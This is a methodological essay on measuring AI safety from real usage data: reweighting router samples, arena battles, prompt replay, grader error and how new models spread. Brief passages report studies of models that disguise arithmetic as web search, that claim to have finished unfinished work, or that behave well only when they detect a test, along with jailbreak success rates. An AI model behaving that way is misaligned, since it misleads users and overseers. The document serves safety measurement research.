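Microsoft's Azure offers one of the few checks on whether OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Demirer and colleagues had records of each Azure customer's daily token use by model from July 2023 to June 2025. These customers are probably older and larger companies than OpenRouter's. Azure also handled about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year.

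On both OpenRouter and Azure, most use doesn't go to the most capable models. In December 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on an index of test results, but 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Azure's customers also mostly used models well below the best available. On both platforms, the leading model varies with the kind of work, as measured by task on OpenRouter and by the customer's industry on Azure. These findings are therefore unlikely to be specific to startups.

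The evidence on new models is roughly consistent too. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took tokens on OpenRouter almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on other developers' models. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, the share of Azure customers that used the two most popular models fell steeply. Those two were presumably older OpenAI models, so GPT-4o also seems to have replaced its predecessors. But the OpenRouter data count tokens while the Azure data count companies, so a company that moves 95% of its work to a new model still counts as a user of the old one in the Azure data.

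The leading developers differ between OpenRouter and Azure. Google and Anthropic together had more than half of OpenRouter's tokens until September 2025, while on Azure almost all usage went to OpenAI's models. This reflects what was for sale, since Azure didn't offer Anthropic's models at the time and OpenAI's were the only ones there with wide use. A company that had already moved its data to Azure might never have tried Claude, even if it would have preferred it.

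Azure's data also includes how many models each company uses, which OpenRouter's public data doesn't. The share of companies using more than one rose from about 25% to nearly 50% in two years, but most of those companies still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. OpenRouter's customers probably spread their use more widely, since easy switching is the main reason to pay for a router.

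The Azure data records the customer's industry but not the task, which is the more important limit for many safety questions. The data can't confirm OpenRouter's shares for programming or role play, and it doesn't include individuals. The Azure check supports OpenRouter's findings about how businesses choose models, but it provides almost no evidence about what people ask them.

### Reweighting, with an example

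If the groups of users in a data source behave differently from each other, and the target product has those groups in different proportions, an average from the source will be wrong for the target. *Reweighting* corrects for this by recalculating the average with the target's proportions.

Suppose a safety classifier flags some conversations from a router as possibly harmful:

| Task | Flagged | Share of conversations on the router | Share on the target product |
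|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 4% | 30% | 1% |
| Programming | 0.1% | 50% | 5% |
| Other | 1% | 20% | 94% |

The router's rate is 0.30 × 4% + 0.50 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 1% = 1.20% + 0.05% + 0.20% = 1.45%.

With the target's shares, it is 0.01 × 4% + 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.94 × 1% = 0.04% + 0.005% + 0.94%, or about 0.99%.

The reweighted figure is about a third lower, mainly because role play, which produces most of the router's flags, is almost absent from the target product. A change in users can also easily look like a change in behavior. If 10 percentage points of the router's traffic moved from programming to role play, perhaps because someone offered a model for free, the overall rate would rise by 0.39 points even if nobody behaved differently.

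All the shares in this table have to be in the same unit as the flag rates, which are per conversation, so they are shares of conversations. Using OpenRouter's token shares instead would give programming two to four times its proper weight.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain. In this example, 95% of the final answer comes from "other", which is only a fifth of the router data. With 10,000 conversations from the router, 2,000 would be in that group and about 20 of them would have flags, so the answer could fall anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4% by chance alone. Another 5,000 conversations from "other" would narrow this range considerably, but 5,000 more about programming would barely change it. A researcher who can choose which transcripts to label should therefore label mostly those from groups that are common on the target.

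A group as large as 94% also contains varied conversations, so it's worth splitting wherever the company publishes enough detail. Suppose that conversations about relationships have a flag rate of 5%, and that they make up 10% of "other" on the router but only 2% on the target. For "other" on the router to average 1%, the rest of it must have a rate of about 0.56%. On the target, the rate for the whole group is then 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.56%, or about 0.64%. The overall estimate falls from 0.99% to 0.65%, because the earlier one treated a mixed group as uniform.

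The most useful groups are those whose flag rates differ widely and whose shares on the target are known. Task is the obvious choice, and language may be another. Companies often publish shares by task and by language but not for the two combined. A method called *raking* can then adjust the weights to match the task shares, then the language shares, and repeat until both fit. Raking assumes that tasks and languages are related on the target much as they are in the source, which may be badly wrong if, for example, nearly all the Thai conversations in the source come from one role-play app.

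The target's shares should also come from about the same time as the source. Anthropic reports that personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so a router sample from a Tuesday should be adjusted using weekday shares. A whole week can also be unusual. The February sample in the March report coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users.

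Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the source. If 10% of the target's conversations are by voice and the router has none, the result applies only to the other 90%, and the paper should state this limit.

### Reporting a range

Reweighting assumes that people in the same group behave alike on the router and the target. The example assumes that 1% of "other" conversations are flagged on both. But the router's users may be more inclined to test limits, even when they ask about cooking or tax. If "other" conversations on the target are only half as likely to be flagged, the calculation becomes 0.04% + 0.005% + 0.47%, or about 0.52%.

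The router data can't reveal this, because the router's flag rates and the target's published shares are the same in both cases. The calculation gives 0.99% whether the true rate is 0.99% or 0.52%, and more transcripts from the router wouldn't help. Finer groups can remove part of the difference, as with relationships above, but some will remain because no set of labels captures every reason people choose one service over another.

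The honest answer is to calculate the result under several assumptions about the difference and publish all of them:

| How often "other" conversations on the target have a flag, compared with the router | Estimate for the target |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 0.52% |
| Equally often | 0.99% |
| One and a half times as often | 1.46% |
| Twice as often | 1.93% |

It also helps to work out how large the difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the paper claims that the target has a lower flag rate than the router's 1.45%. Solving 0.045% + 0.94% × *f* = 1.45% gives *f* ≈ 1.5, so the claim holds unless "other" conversations on the target are flagged at least 1.5 times as often as those on the router. Readers can then judge the claim by whether they find that difference plausible. A claim that the target's rate is below 1% would be much less robust, since it fails if "other"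 conversations are flagged even 2% more often on the target than on the router.

A researcher could write, "After adjusting for task, we estimate that 0.5–1.9% of conversations on the target would be flagged, assuming that its users are between half and twice as likely to be flagged as the router's users doing the same task." The range due to chance belongs beside this one as a separate number. The estimate is based on only 20 flagged conversations, so combining the two ranges would widen it to about 0.3–2.8%.

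Choosing the limits is the hard part. "Half to twice" is just a convention unless some evidence supports it. One easy way to get evidence is to run the same classifier on several public collections, such as WildChat and the Arena release, and compare the rates within one group. If the rate for ordinary writing requests varies threefold between them, a range of half to twice is too narrow. Similar rates would be mildly reassuring, but the people in all of these collections agreed to let strangers read their conversations, so they may all differ from ordinary users in the same direction.

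Donated histories would be a better test, because they come from people's normal use of a mainstream product. *Bowling with ChatGPT* recruited people who said they used ChatGPT and collected their past conversations, most of which they had written without a study in mind. People can still decline to donate if their history embarrasses them, so even these rates are probably too low for the most sensitive subjects. The team doesn't share the conversations with third parties and will delete them within three years of the project's end, but it might be willing to run another researcher's classifier on them and return only the counts. That would be enough to replace "half to twice" with a measured ratio.

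## Comparing how models behave on the same kinds of request

Many safety questions are about models more than users, such as whether one model refuses more often than another or is vulnerable to more jailbreaks. Answering them requires similar requests for each model, but not a representative sample of users. The weakest design compares the answers each model gave to its own users. Arena battles are better, because the site chooses which models answer. Stronger still is *replay*, in which the researcher sends the same real prompts to every model and grades the new answers.

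### The requests each model attracted

LMSYS-Chat-1M shows how the weakest design fails, because Zheng and colleagues published both a comparison of this kind and a small replay. They ran OpenAI's moderation service on every message. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the service flagged any of the user's messages, and as a success if it flagged any of the model's answers. For the replay, they gave 50 jailbreak conversations from the dataset to six models. The first three percentage columns below are calculated from their counts.

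| Model | Conversations with a flagged user message | Conversations with a flagged answer | Successes per 100 attempts | Flagged answers in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 22.8% | 21.6% | 95 | Not tested |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.9% | 3.4% | 69 | 74% |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.2% | 2.7% | 85 | 66% (version 1.5) |
| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 30 | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.3% | 1.2% | 54 | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 23 | 18% |
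| Llama-2-13B-chat | 2.8% | 0.2% | 6 | 16% |

Flagged answers were eight times as common in conversations with Vicuna-33B as with Vicuna-13B, a smaller model from the same family, but Vicuna-33B's users also sent flagged messages seven times as often. Per attempt, the difference in safety between the two models is much smaller, at 95 against 85.

Dividing by attempts helps, but it doesn't show which model is safer. GPT-4 looks slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo per conversation, much better per attempt, and exactly the same in the replay. The attempts may have differed between the two models, since people could have saved their most elaborate jailbreaks for GPT-4 or kept trying longer.

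The replay is also weak evidence because it used only 50 prompts. A rate of 34% is 17 prompts, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 47%. Claude 2 and Llama-2-13B-chat differ by a single prompt. Zheng and colleagues also chose the "top" five attempts from each of ten models. If that means the most successful ones, each of those ten models was tested on five prompts that had already worked on it.

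Differences between users can distort comparisons even within one model's traffic. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to study whether refusals drive users away. Users of Koala-13B, a small open-weight model, were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for the text of the prompt and its risk score cut the gap to 3 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the raw gap came from the prompts, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses.

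Kireyev also got two different results for the same version of GPT-4o. In WildChat's general traffic, a refusal led to a drop of 7.6 points, but in a sample with more risky prompts, the drop was only 2.9 points. If the results had come from different models, a researcher would probably have attributed the gap to the models.

A researcher who has only old logs can follow Kireyev and look for near-identical prompts that people happened to send to both models. Most matches should come from popular jailbreaks and templates, with very few from ordinary requests, so the result may apply only to jailbreaks and templates. The dates should also match, because the overall refusal rate in Kireyev's largest samples tripled during the collection period.

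### What random assignment fixes

In an arena battle, both models answer the same prompt and the user chooses neither, so one model can't attract riskier users than its opponent. But any two models share few prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's prepared version of the July 2025 Arena release has 128,287 comparisons of 53 models, or about 4,800 answers per model. Those models form 1,378 possible pairs, so a researcher comparing two models on identical prompts has only about 93 prompts on average. Different pairs almost never share a prompt, so using all 4,800 answers per model means accepting prompts that are only similar on average.

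Models in an arena may not face similar opponents. Chatbot Arena shows some pairs more often than others because close contests need more votes to settle. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues describe, GPT-4 Turbo had 3,053 contests with Claude 2.1 and 106 with Llama-2-7B-chat. This matters most for win rates, since a model that usually faces strong opponents will win less often than an equally good model that faces weak ones.

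To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance. Arena's list of key fields in the July 2025 release doesn't include these probabilities, so an outsider has to estimate them from how often each pair appears.

The weights don't correct for time. Votes surge when a new model arrives, and visitors presumably type more test questions on those days, many of which go to the new model. Comparing two models only on dates when both were available removes much of this problem.

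*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena, and found that users had picked the two models themselves in 19% of cases. Those battles weren't random, so a comparison that relies on random assignment should leave them out. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* shows how uneven users' choices can be. On Scale's chat platform, users talked to GPT-4.1 far more than to any other model, while the company spread its battles more evenly.

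One name can also refer to more than one model. In April 2025, Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena but released a different version for download. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Any refusal rate calculated from the first version's battles would describe a model that almost nobody could run. Matching the full name in the data, including any date or "experimental" label, helps avoid this mistake.

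With these precautions, arena data can show broad differences in refusals. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found that closed models on LMArena refused more often than open ones. Both kinds of model were answering the same pool of visitors, so this is much better evidence than a comparison of refusal rates on ChatGPT and OpenRouter, which have different users, would be.

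### What votes reward

Voters often punish behavior that a safety researcher would want, so their votes are not reliable grades on their own. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied 49,938 single-question battles from Chatbot Arena. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to separate *ethical refusals* ("I can't help with that request") from *technical* ones ("I don't have access to real-time data").

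| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of battles against normal answers. Voters penalized refusals less when they were easier to justify. When OpenAI's moderation service flagged the prompt as unsafe, ethical refusals won 11% of battles and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for other prompts. They won 15% of battles on prompts about illegal activity, but still lost more than twice as often as they won.

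*EvalTree* (2025) likewise reports that arena voters tend to prefer toxic answers over refusals. A developer that trains its models to rank higher on the leaderboard therefore has a reason to make them refuse less often, even when refusing is right.

Some of the penalty comes from how models refuse. In Pasch's data, an ethical refusal that was one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that participants in a controlled experiment reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help. Response style explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found a response, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. A model that refuses bluntly could therefore lose more votes than one that refuses just as often but explains why.

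Voters also slightly favor answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user's claims. In 12,759 Chatbot Arena cases, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable in the rest.

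Much of this is harmless because the user is often right. The gap was 14.2 points for correct factual claims, where agreeing is simply accurate. The worrying gap is the 23.4 points for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators recruited across five countries, the same gap was −2.3 points. The preference for flattery may therefore reflect arena voters, or how arenas ask for votes, more than people in general.

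Two other studies had slightly different results. *ELEPHANT* (2025) covers 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets and reports that the preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants did not find a model more useful or enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. People may like the amount of flattery models already give without wanting more.

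Formatting affects votes too. Zilinskas and colleagues added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability that answer A wins is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + ...)).

Here *a* and *b* are the models' scores, each *d* is a difference in style between the two answers (for instance, how much more bold text there is in answer A), and each *g* measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. With all the measures included, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%. A more varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%, and greater length by 8.3%. These effects are small for a single vote, since 11% higher odds turn an even chance of winning into a 52.6% chance.

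However, they add up over thousands of votes. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and GPT-OSS-120b fell by 48. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, because a longer answer may simply be more complete. They recommend publishing both rankings.

Arena has shown a style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). It adjusts for length, headers, lists and bold text. Anyone who compares rankings from before and after that date should choose the same view for both.

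Because most refusals are short and plain, adjusting for length and formatting probably also removes part of the penalty for refusing. A model that refuses often may therefore rank higher after the adjustment for a reason unrelated to the quality of its other answers. A researcher could check this by adding refusal to the style measures. Some influences on votes don't appear in the text. *compar:IA* notes that voters may favor the faster answer, and that some may not read both answers carefully.

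Small differences in score often mean nothing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) objected that entering one model twice could produce substantially different scores. LMArena replied that the two scores, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping margins of error of roughly 20 points or more. A 15-point lead on the arena's scale corresponds to winning about 52% of the time. LMArena's reply seems right for this example, and it also implies that such a lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

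### Replaying the same prompts

Replay uses no voters and gives every model the same prompts, so models can be compared on thousands of shared prompts. It also works for models released after the data was collected and for models that were never paired in an arena. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) is a typical recent example. The researchers found 14,727 security and privacy prompts in WildChat, selected 270 that asked for advice, and sent each one ten times to each of five current models.

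The main limitation of replaying logged conversations on a new model is that the user's later messages respond to the old model's answers. A researcher can replay only the first messages, which leaves out what happens when users push back. Or the researcher can keep the old conversation and ask the new model for only the last answer, but the new model might have steered that conversation elsewhere. For example, the old model may have already given in to a jailbreak that the new one might have refused.

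The importance of earlier messages varies by topic. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, only 10 of 171 prompts in a sample of conversations depended on what came before. The share is probably much higher in gradual jailbreaks and in conversations where a user slowly comes to rely on a chatbot for comfort. Neither version of replay can show whether a model would have encouraged that reliance over twenty messages.

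The choice of prompts also determines what the result means. *TRACE* (2026) uses 1,993 prompts, some of them artificial attacks and the rest WildChat prompts labeled "safe". This mix is reasonable for comparing how models handle both kinds of prompt, but the overall failure rate depends on how many attacks the researchers included, so it doesn't estimate how often models fail in real use.

### Does replay predict real use?

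OpenAI has tested this with private data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They then used an automatic grader to check the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or lying about tools. After release, they ran the same grader on the model's real conversations and compared the rates. Their analysis covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models.

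When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For the types of prohibited content where OpenAI also had a standard test built from difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time and the standard test 54%. Replay did less well at predicting exact rates for GPT-5.4. It beat the simple guess that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because many rates did stay about the same.

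The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while appearing to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that using old conversations would by itself have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. An outsider who replays prompts through an API should expect a similar problem, because ChatGPT adds instructions and tools that the API user doesn't see. If the host runs an altered model, that adds another source of error.

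Models seem less likely to recognize a replayed conversation as a test than a standard evaluation. A GPT-5.2 detector, asked to tell tests from real use, labeled at least 98.9% of the standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Replay is therefore more likely to expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

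Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 public WildChat conversations. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate, given that people wrote the WildChat prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For comparing models, though, the more relevant result is that WildChat data correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior 63.9% of the time. Chance is 50%, so a ranking of similar models on one narrow behavior deserves little confidence.

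Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that 95% of predictions from WildChat for five OpenAI models were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is close enough to tell a failure that happens once in a hundred answers from one that happens once in a hundred thousand. For the six behaviors most connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they contained little for an agent to do.

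Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

This is striking because Petri tests for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat contains mostly everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary prompts may reveal a general tendency that also appears in serious cases, or that common failures, such as made-up facts, may dominate Petri's overall scores. They don't know which is true. If common failures do dominate, we could learn little about rare, dangerous behavior from either ranking.

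Only OpenAI can run the check against private data, and the check covers only OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so it may predict ChatGPT better than it predicts Claude or Gemini.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Even with a perfect grader, detecting rare failures takes many answers. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The average model in the 2025 Arena release has 4,800 answers, so a model with no failures in that many answers could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. At that rate, a product with a billion conversations a day could have about 600,000 failures a day.

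Showing that two models differ usually takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

answers from each model.

| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
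| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

The Arena release is thus large enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%, but about five times too small to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. For questions about dangerous requests, the usable sample is smaller. Moderation software flagged 3% of requests in Chiang and colleagues' data and 4.7% in *EvalTree*'s. At those rates, an average model has only about 145 to 230 answers to flagged prompts, too few to distinguish a refusal rate of 50% from one of 60%.

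These numbers are right only if every answer is independent, which is often not the case. The security study collected 2,700 answers per model, but from only 270 prompts, so its results are more reliable for those prompts than for security advice in general. Repeated conversations from heavy users aren't independent either. In one of Kireyev's samples, allowing for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times as large. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 29,936 conversations in that sample gave only about as precise an estimate as 700 independent ones would.

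Replay can detect smaller differences than the formula suggests, because every model answers the same prompts. Suppose that model A fails on 20 of 10,000 prompts and model B on 40, and that both fail on 15 of the same prompts. The 15 shared failures don't help show which model is worse, so the comparison depends on the 5 prompts that only A fails and the 25 that only B fails. The difference of 20 failures is about 2.6 standard errors if the samples are treated as separate, and about 3.7 if the results are paired by prompt.

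Comparing many models requires a stricter significance threshold. With 53 equally safe models, testing all 1,378 pairs at the 5% level would falsely flag about 69 pairs as different. Choosing a few comparisons in advance is safer.

Random samples of any practical size may not contain the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of 1 million would probably miss. They suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for this with weights, which works only if someone can guess which conversations those are.

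### When the grader makes more errors than the models

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most studies use software or another language model to grade them. When failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. Model A fails 0.1% of the time and model B 0.2%. The grader will flag 0.09% + 0.999% = 1.09% of A's answers and 0.18% + 0.998% = 1.18% of B's. B fails twice as often as A but is flagged only 8% more often, so detecting the difference takes about 222,000 answers per model instead of the 23,500 needed with a perfect grader.

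A larger sample would eventually solve that problem if the grader's error rates were the same for both models. If they differ, the ranking can reverse. Suppose A's answers contain more warnings about danger, and the grader wrongly flags 1.2% of those answers instead of 1%. A's total rises to 1.29%, which makes the safer model look worse. Collecting more answers would then make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

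Real graders are often less accurate than the one in this example:

- Pasch's classifier put 88% of test answers in the right one of five categories.
- The two language models that Kireyev used to detect refusals agreed on 89% of answers.
- Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples.
- In *Safety Nudges* (2026), the best of ten grading prompts correctly judged whether 75% of 100 conversations had a safety problem. An independent human annotator managed 71%.

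The last result is a reminder that "accuracy" means agreement with somebody's labels, and that careful people disagree about what counts as a problem.

Researchers also tend to test graders on sets with many failures, which makes the graders look more accurate than they will be on ordinary traffic. Ethical refusals made up 17% of the answers that Pasch labeled by hand, but the classifier found only 2.7% in the full data. If it had mislabeled 1% of the other answers as ethical refusals, more than a third of the refusals it found would have been false. The main result would still hold in this case, because normal answers mislabeled as refusals would raise the measured win rate for refusals, making the true penalty for refusing larger than the published one.

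Errors unrelated to the outcome usually shrink a difference in this way, but errors related to it can create one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models used as evaluators depart from human preferences most on length and vagueness. Longer answers also win more arena votes, so a grader that counts length as agreement would find too much flattery among the winners. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other graders and found a gap in the same direction, which is some evidence against this explanation, although all three graders could share the same bias.

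A grader may also favor models from its own developer. Sheahan and Carroll worry about this in their comparison of four developers because an OpenAI model did the grading. They tried a second grader, o3, and the order of the 15 models hardly changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both graders could share a preference for OpenAI's answers. A grader from another developer would have been a better test.

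The worst answers can also be the hardest to grade. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat to moderate messages, and it refused nearly every time. Kireyev had to use a second grader where OpenAI's content filter had blocked the first. A study that silently drops such cases loses many of the answers it was meant to find. Older automatic labels also miss toxic messages. On a test made up mostly of toxic messages that one version of OpenAI's moderation service had missed, the next version scored 0.36 out of 1, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. The jailbreak counts in LMSYS-Chat-1M are therefore probably too low.

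When failures are rare, the easiest remedy is to read every answer the grader flags. In the example above, that would be about 50 of a model's 4,800 answers, which two people could check in an afternoon without knowing which model wrote them. This removes nearly all the false alarms but doesn't recover the failures the grader missed. A random sample of unflagged answers would probably contain none of those, so a better check is to mix in a few hundred known failures, written in the style of each model, and measure the share the grader catches. If it catches 90% of one model's failures and 60% of another's, a 1.5-fold difference in their measured failure rates may come entirely from the grader.

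## Following users and risks from one model to another

The harm from a weak safeguard depends partly on how many people use the model and for how long. Replay can measure the weakness, but only usage data shows how much traffic the model gets. Learning what people do after a refusal is harder because it requires records of individual users, which OpenRouter doesn't publish.

### How fast new models spread

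Tencent introduced Hy4 Flash on November 16, 2026. By November 22, the model had handled 10.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, about 5% of the week's total, and ranked fourth among all models (Liu, 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*). A month-long safety evaluation would come out after weeks of heavy use.

Fradkin found a similar pattern in three releases from early 2025. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro jumped at release and leveled off within a few weeks, although use of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing at a slower rate. But most models don't become as popular as these three. In Fradkin's data, the median was 27 million prompt tokens per model per day and the mean was 734 million, so a few models had most of the traffic.

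The most popular models also change quickly. Demirer and colleagues report that the ten most used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them had existed in February.

None of this shows whether models with weak safeguards spread faster than others. OpenRouter's rankings don't measure safeguards, so a researcher would have to measure them separately, for example by replaying the same prompts on each new model and recording refusals. The researcher could then compare refusal rates with each model's token use one month after release, allowing for price, test scores and free offers. Free offers matter a lot. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week of its release in August 2025, after xAI subsidized it and made deals with coding apps, one of which offered it for free. The list of models should come from release announcements, because the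 daily rankings omit any model that never reached the top 50.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, used OpenRouter's request counts to measure how widely a model had spread. It cited OpenRouter's figure of 97.5 million requests over four weeks, or about 3.5 million a day. This is a minimum for the model's total use, since it leaves out use through the developer's own products, through other routes to hosts, and on private machines.

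Using such a count and a failure rate from a safety test to estimate how many malicious requests a model helped with also requires the share of requests that are malicious, which neither source can supply. If the share were one in 10,000, to take an invented figure, the 97.5 million requests would include 9,750 malicious ones. A model that complied with 90% of those would help with 8,775, while a safer model that complied with 10% would help with 975. The failure rate may also be different in real use, because test prompts are often more openly malicious than real ones.

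The count does support the narrower claim that the model was widely used when CAISI tested it. OpenRouter's summary doesn't name the model or give the dates, so a reader comparing the count with CAISI's safety findings would need to get those details from the evaluation itself and check that the count and the findings cover the same version.

### What a new model replaces

A safer model reduces risk more if people use it instead of an older model than if they use both. On OpenRouter, whether new models replace older ones varies by developer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took tokens from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet then took tokens from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although many customers stayed with 3.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 seem to have added to total use without taking much from other models. When Grok Code Fast 1 arrived, use of Claude 4 Sonnet,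 perhaps the best coding model at the time, continued on its earlier trend.

The economists plotted daily tokens for the new model and the five most popular existing ones, from 20 days before each release to 20 days after, and looked for an abrupt change. This works only if nothing else important happened in those weeks. Fradkin gives the example of a large app starting to use OpenRouter at the same time. Two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, used about 546 billion tokens in the week before April 11, 2025, roughly 30% of OpenRouter's total. The arrival of one app that size could easily be mistaken for a new model expanding the market.

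Fast growth can also hide a model's loss of customers. OpenRouter's daily tokens rose about fivefold between January and April 2025. If a model loses 10% of its customers in a month and the rest send 20% more tokens, its total still rises by 8%. The evidence that Sonnet models replaced each other is therefore stronger than the evidence that Gemini and Grok replaced nothing.

Lisk (2026), a student paper from New York University, estimates substitution from prices instead. If one open-weight model's price rises by 10%, use of another open-weight model rises by about 1.3% on average, while use of a closed model rises by less than 0.1%. The pattern is similar when a closed model's price rises, so customers seem to switch about 15 times more readily within each group than between the two. Lisk assigns products to these groups in advance, so the result partly depends on whether that division is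 right.

If Lisk is right, a closed model that became slightly more expensive would lose few users to open-weight models. A closed model that started refusing more requests might not keep its users, though, because someone who accepts a 10% price rise may still leave when the model won't write the next chapter of their story.

Fradkin found that each of four popular apps used a mix of models. In SillyTavern, for example, DeepSeek and Claude models led, with many smaller ones behind them. But in the Azure data, most companies that used several models sent over 90% of their tokens to one, though a substantial share sent at least 15% to a second. The app and company findings are compatible because an app's total combines many people. If 600 users of an app only ever choose Claude and 400 only ever choose Gemini, the app's total includes two models even though each user chooses only one.

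OpenRouter's newsletter edition on "model portfolios" covers this for individual customers. It also covers which tasks customers keep on the same model longest, which is useful for safety work because it suggests where an old model's weaknesses will persist. The December 2025 working paper is the right citation for the Azure result. The 2026 version by Demirer and colleagues, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract doesn't mention price elasticities or the use of several models.

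### How long old versions stay in use

Some people still use Claude Sonnet 4.5, the subject of the newsletter's edition on "version lag", probably in part because changing models takes work. An app maker has to test its instructions on the new model and may have to rewrite them. If nobody does this, one line of old code can keep thousands of people on an old version.

How quickly users move to a new version of a model depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 almost as soon as each came out. In trivia and marketing, the leading model in late 2025 was still an older version of Gemini, even though Gemini 2.5 was available. Programming accounts for the most tokens, so relying on it overstates how fast other uses move to a safer version.

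Most models lose 60–70% of their users in the first month, according to Tunguz (2025). A model's total usage can still hold steady if new users replace them or the remaining ones become more active, so a flat line in the rankings doesn't mean that the same people are still using the model.

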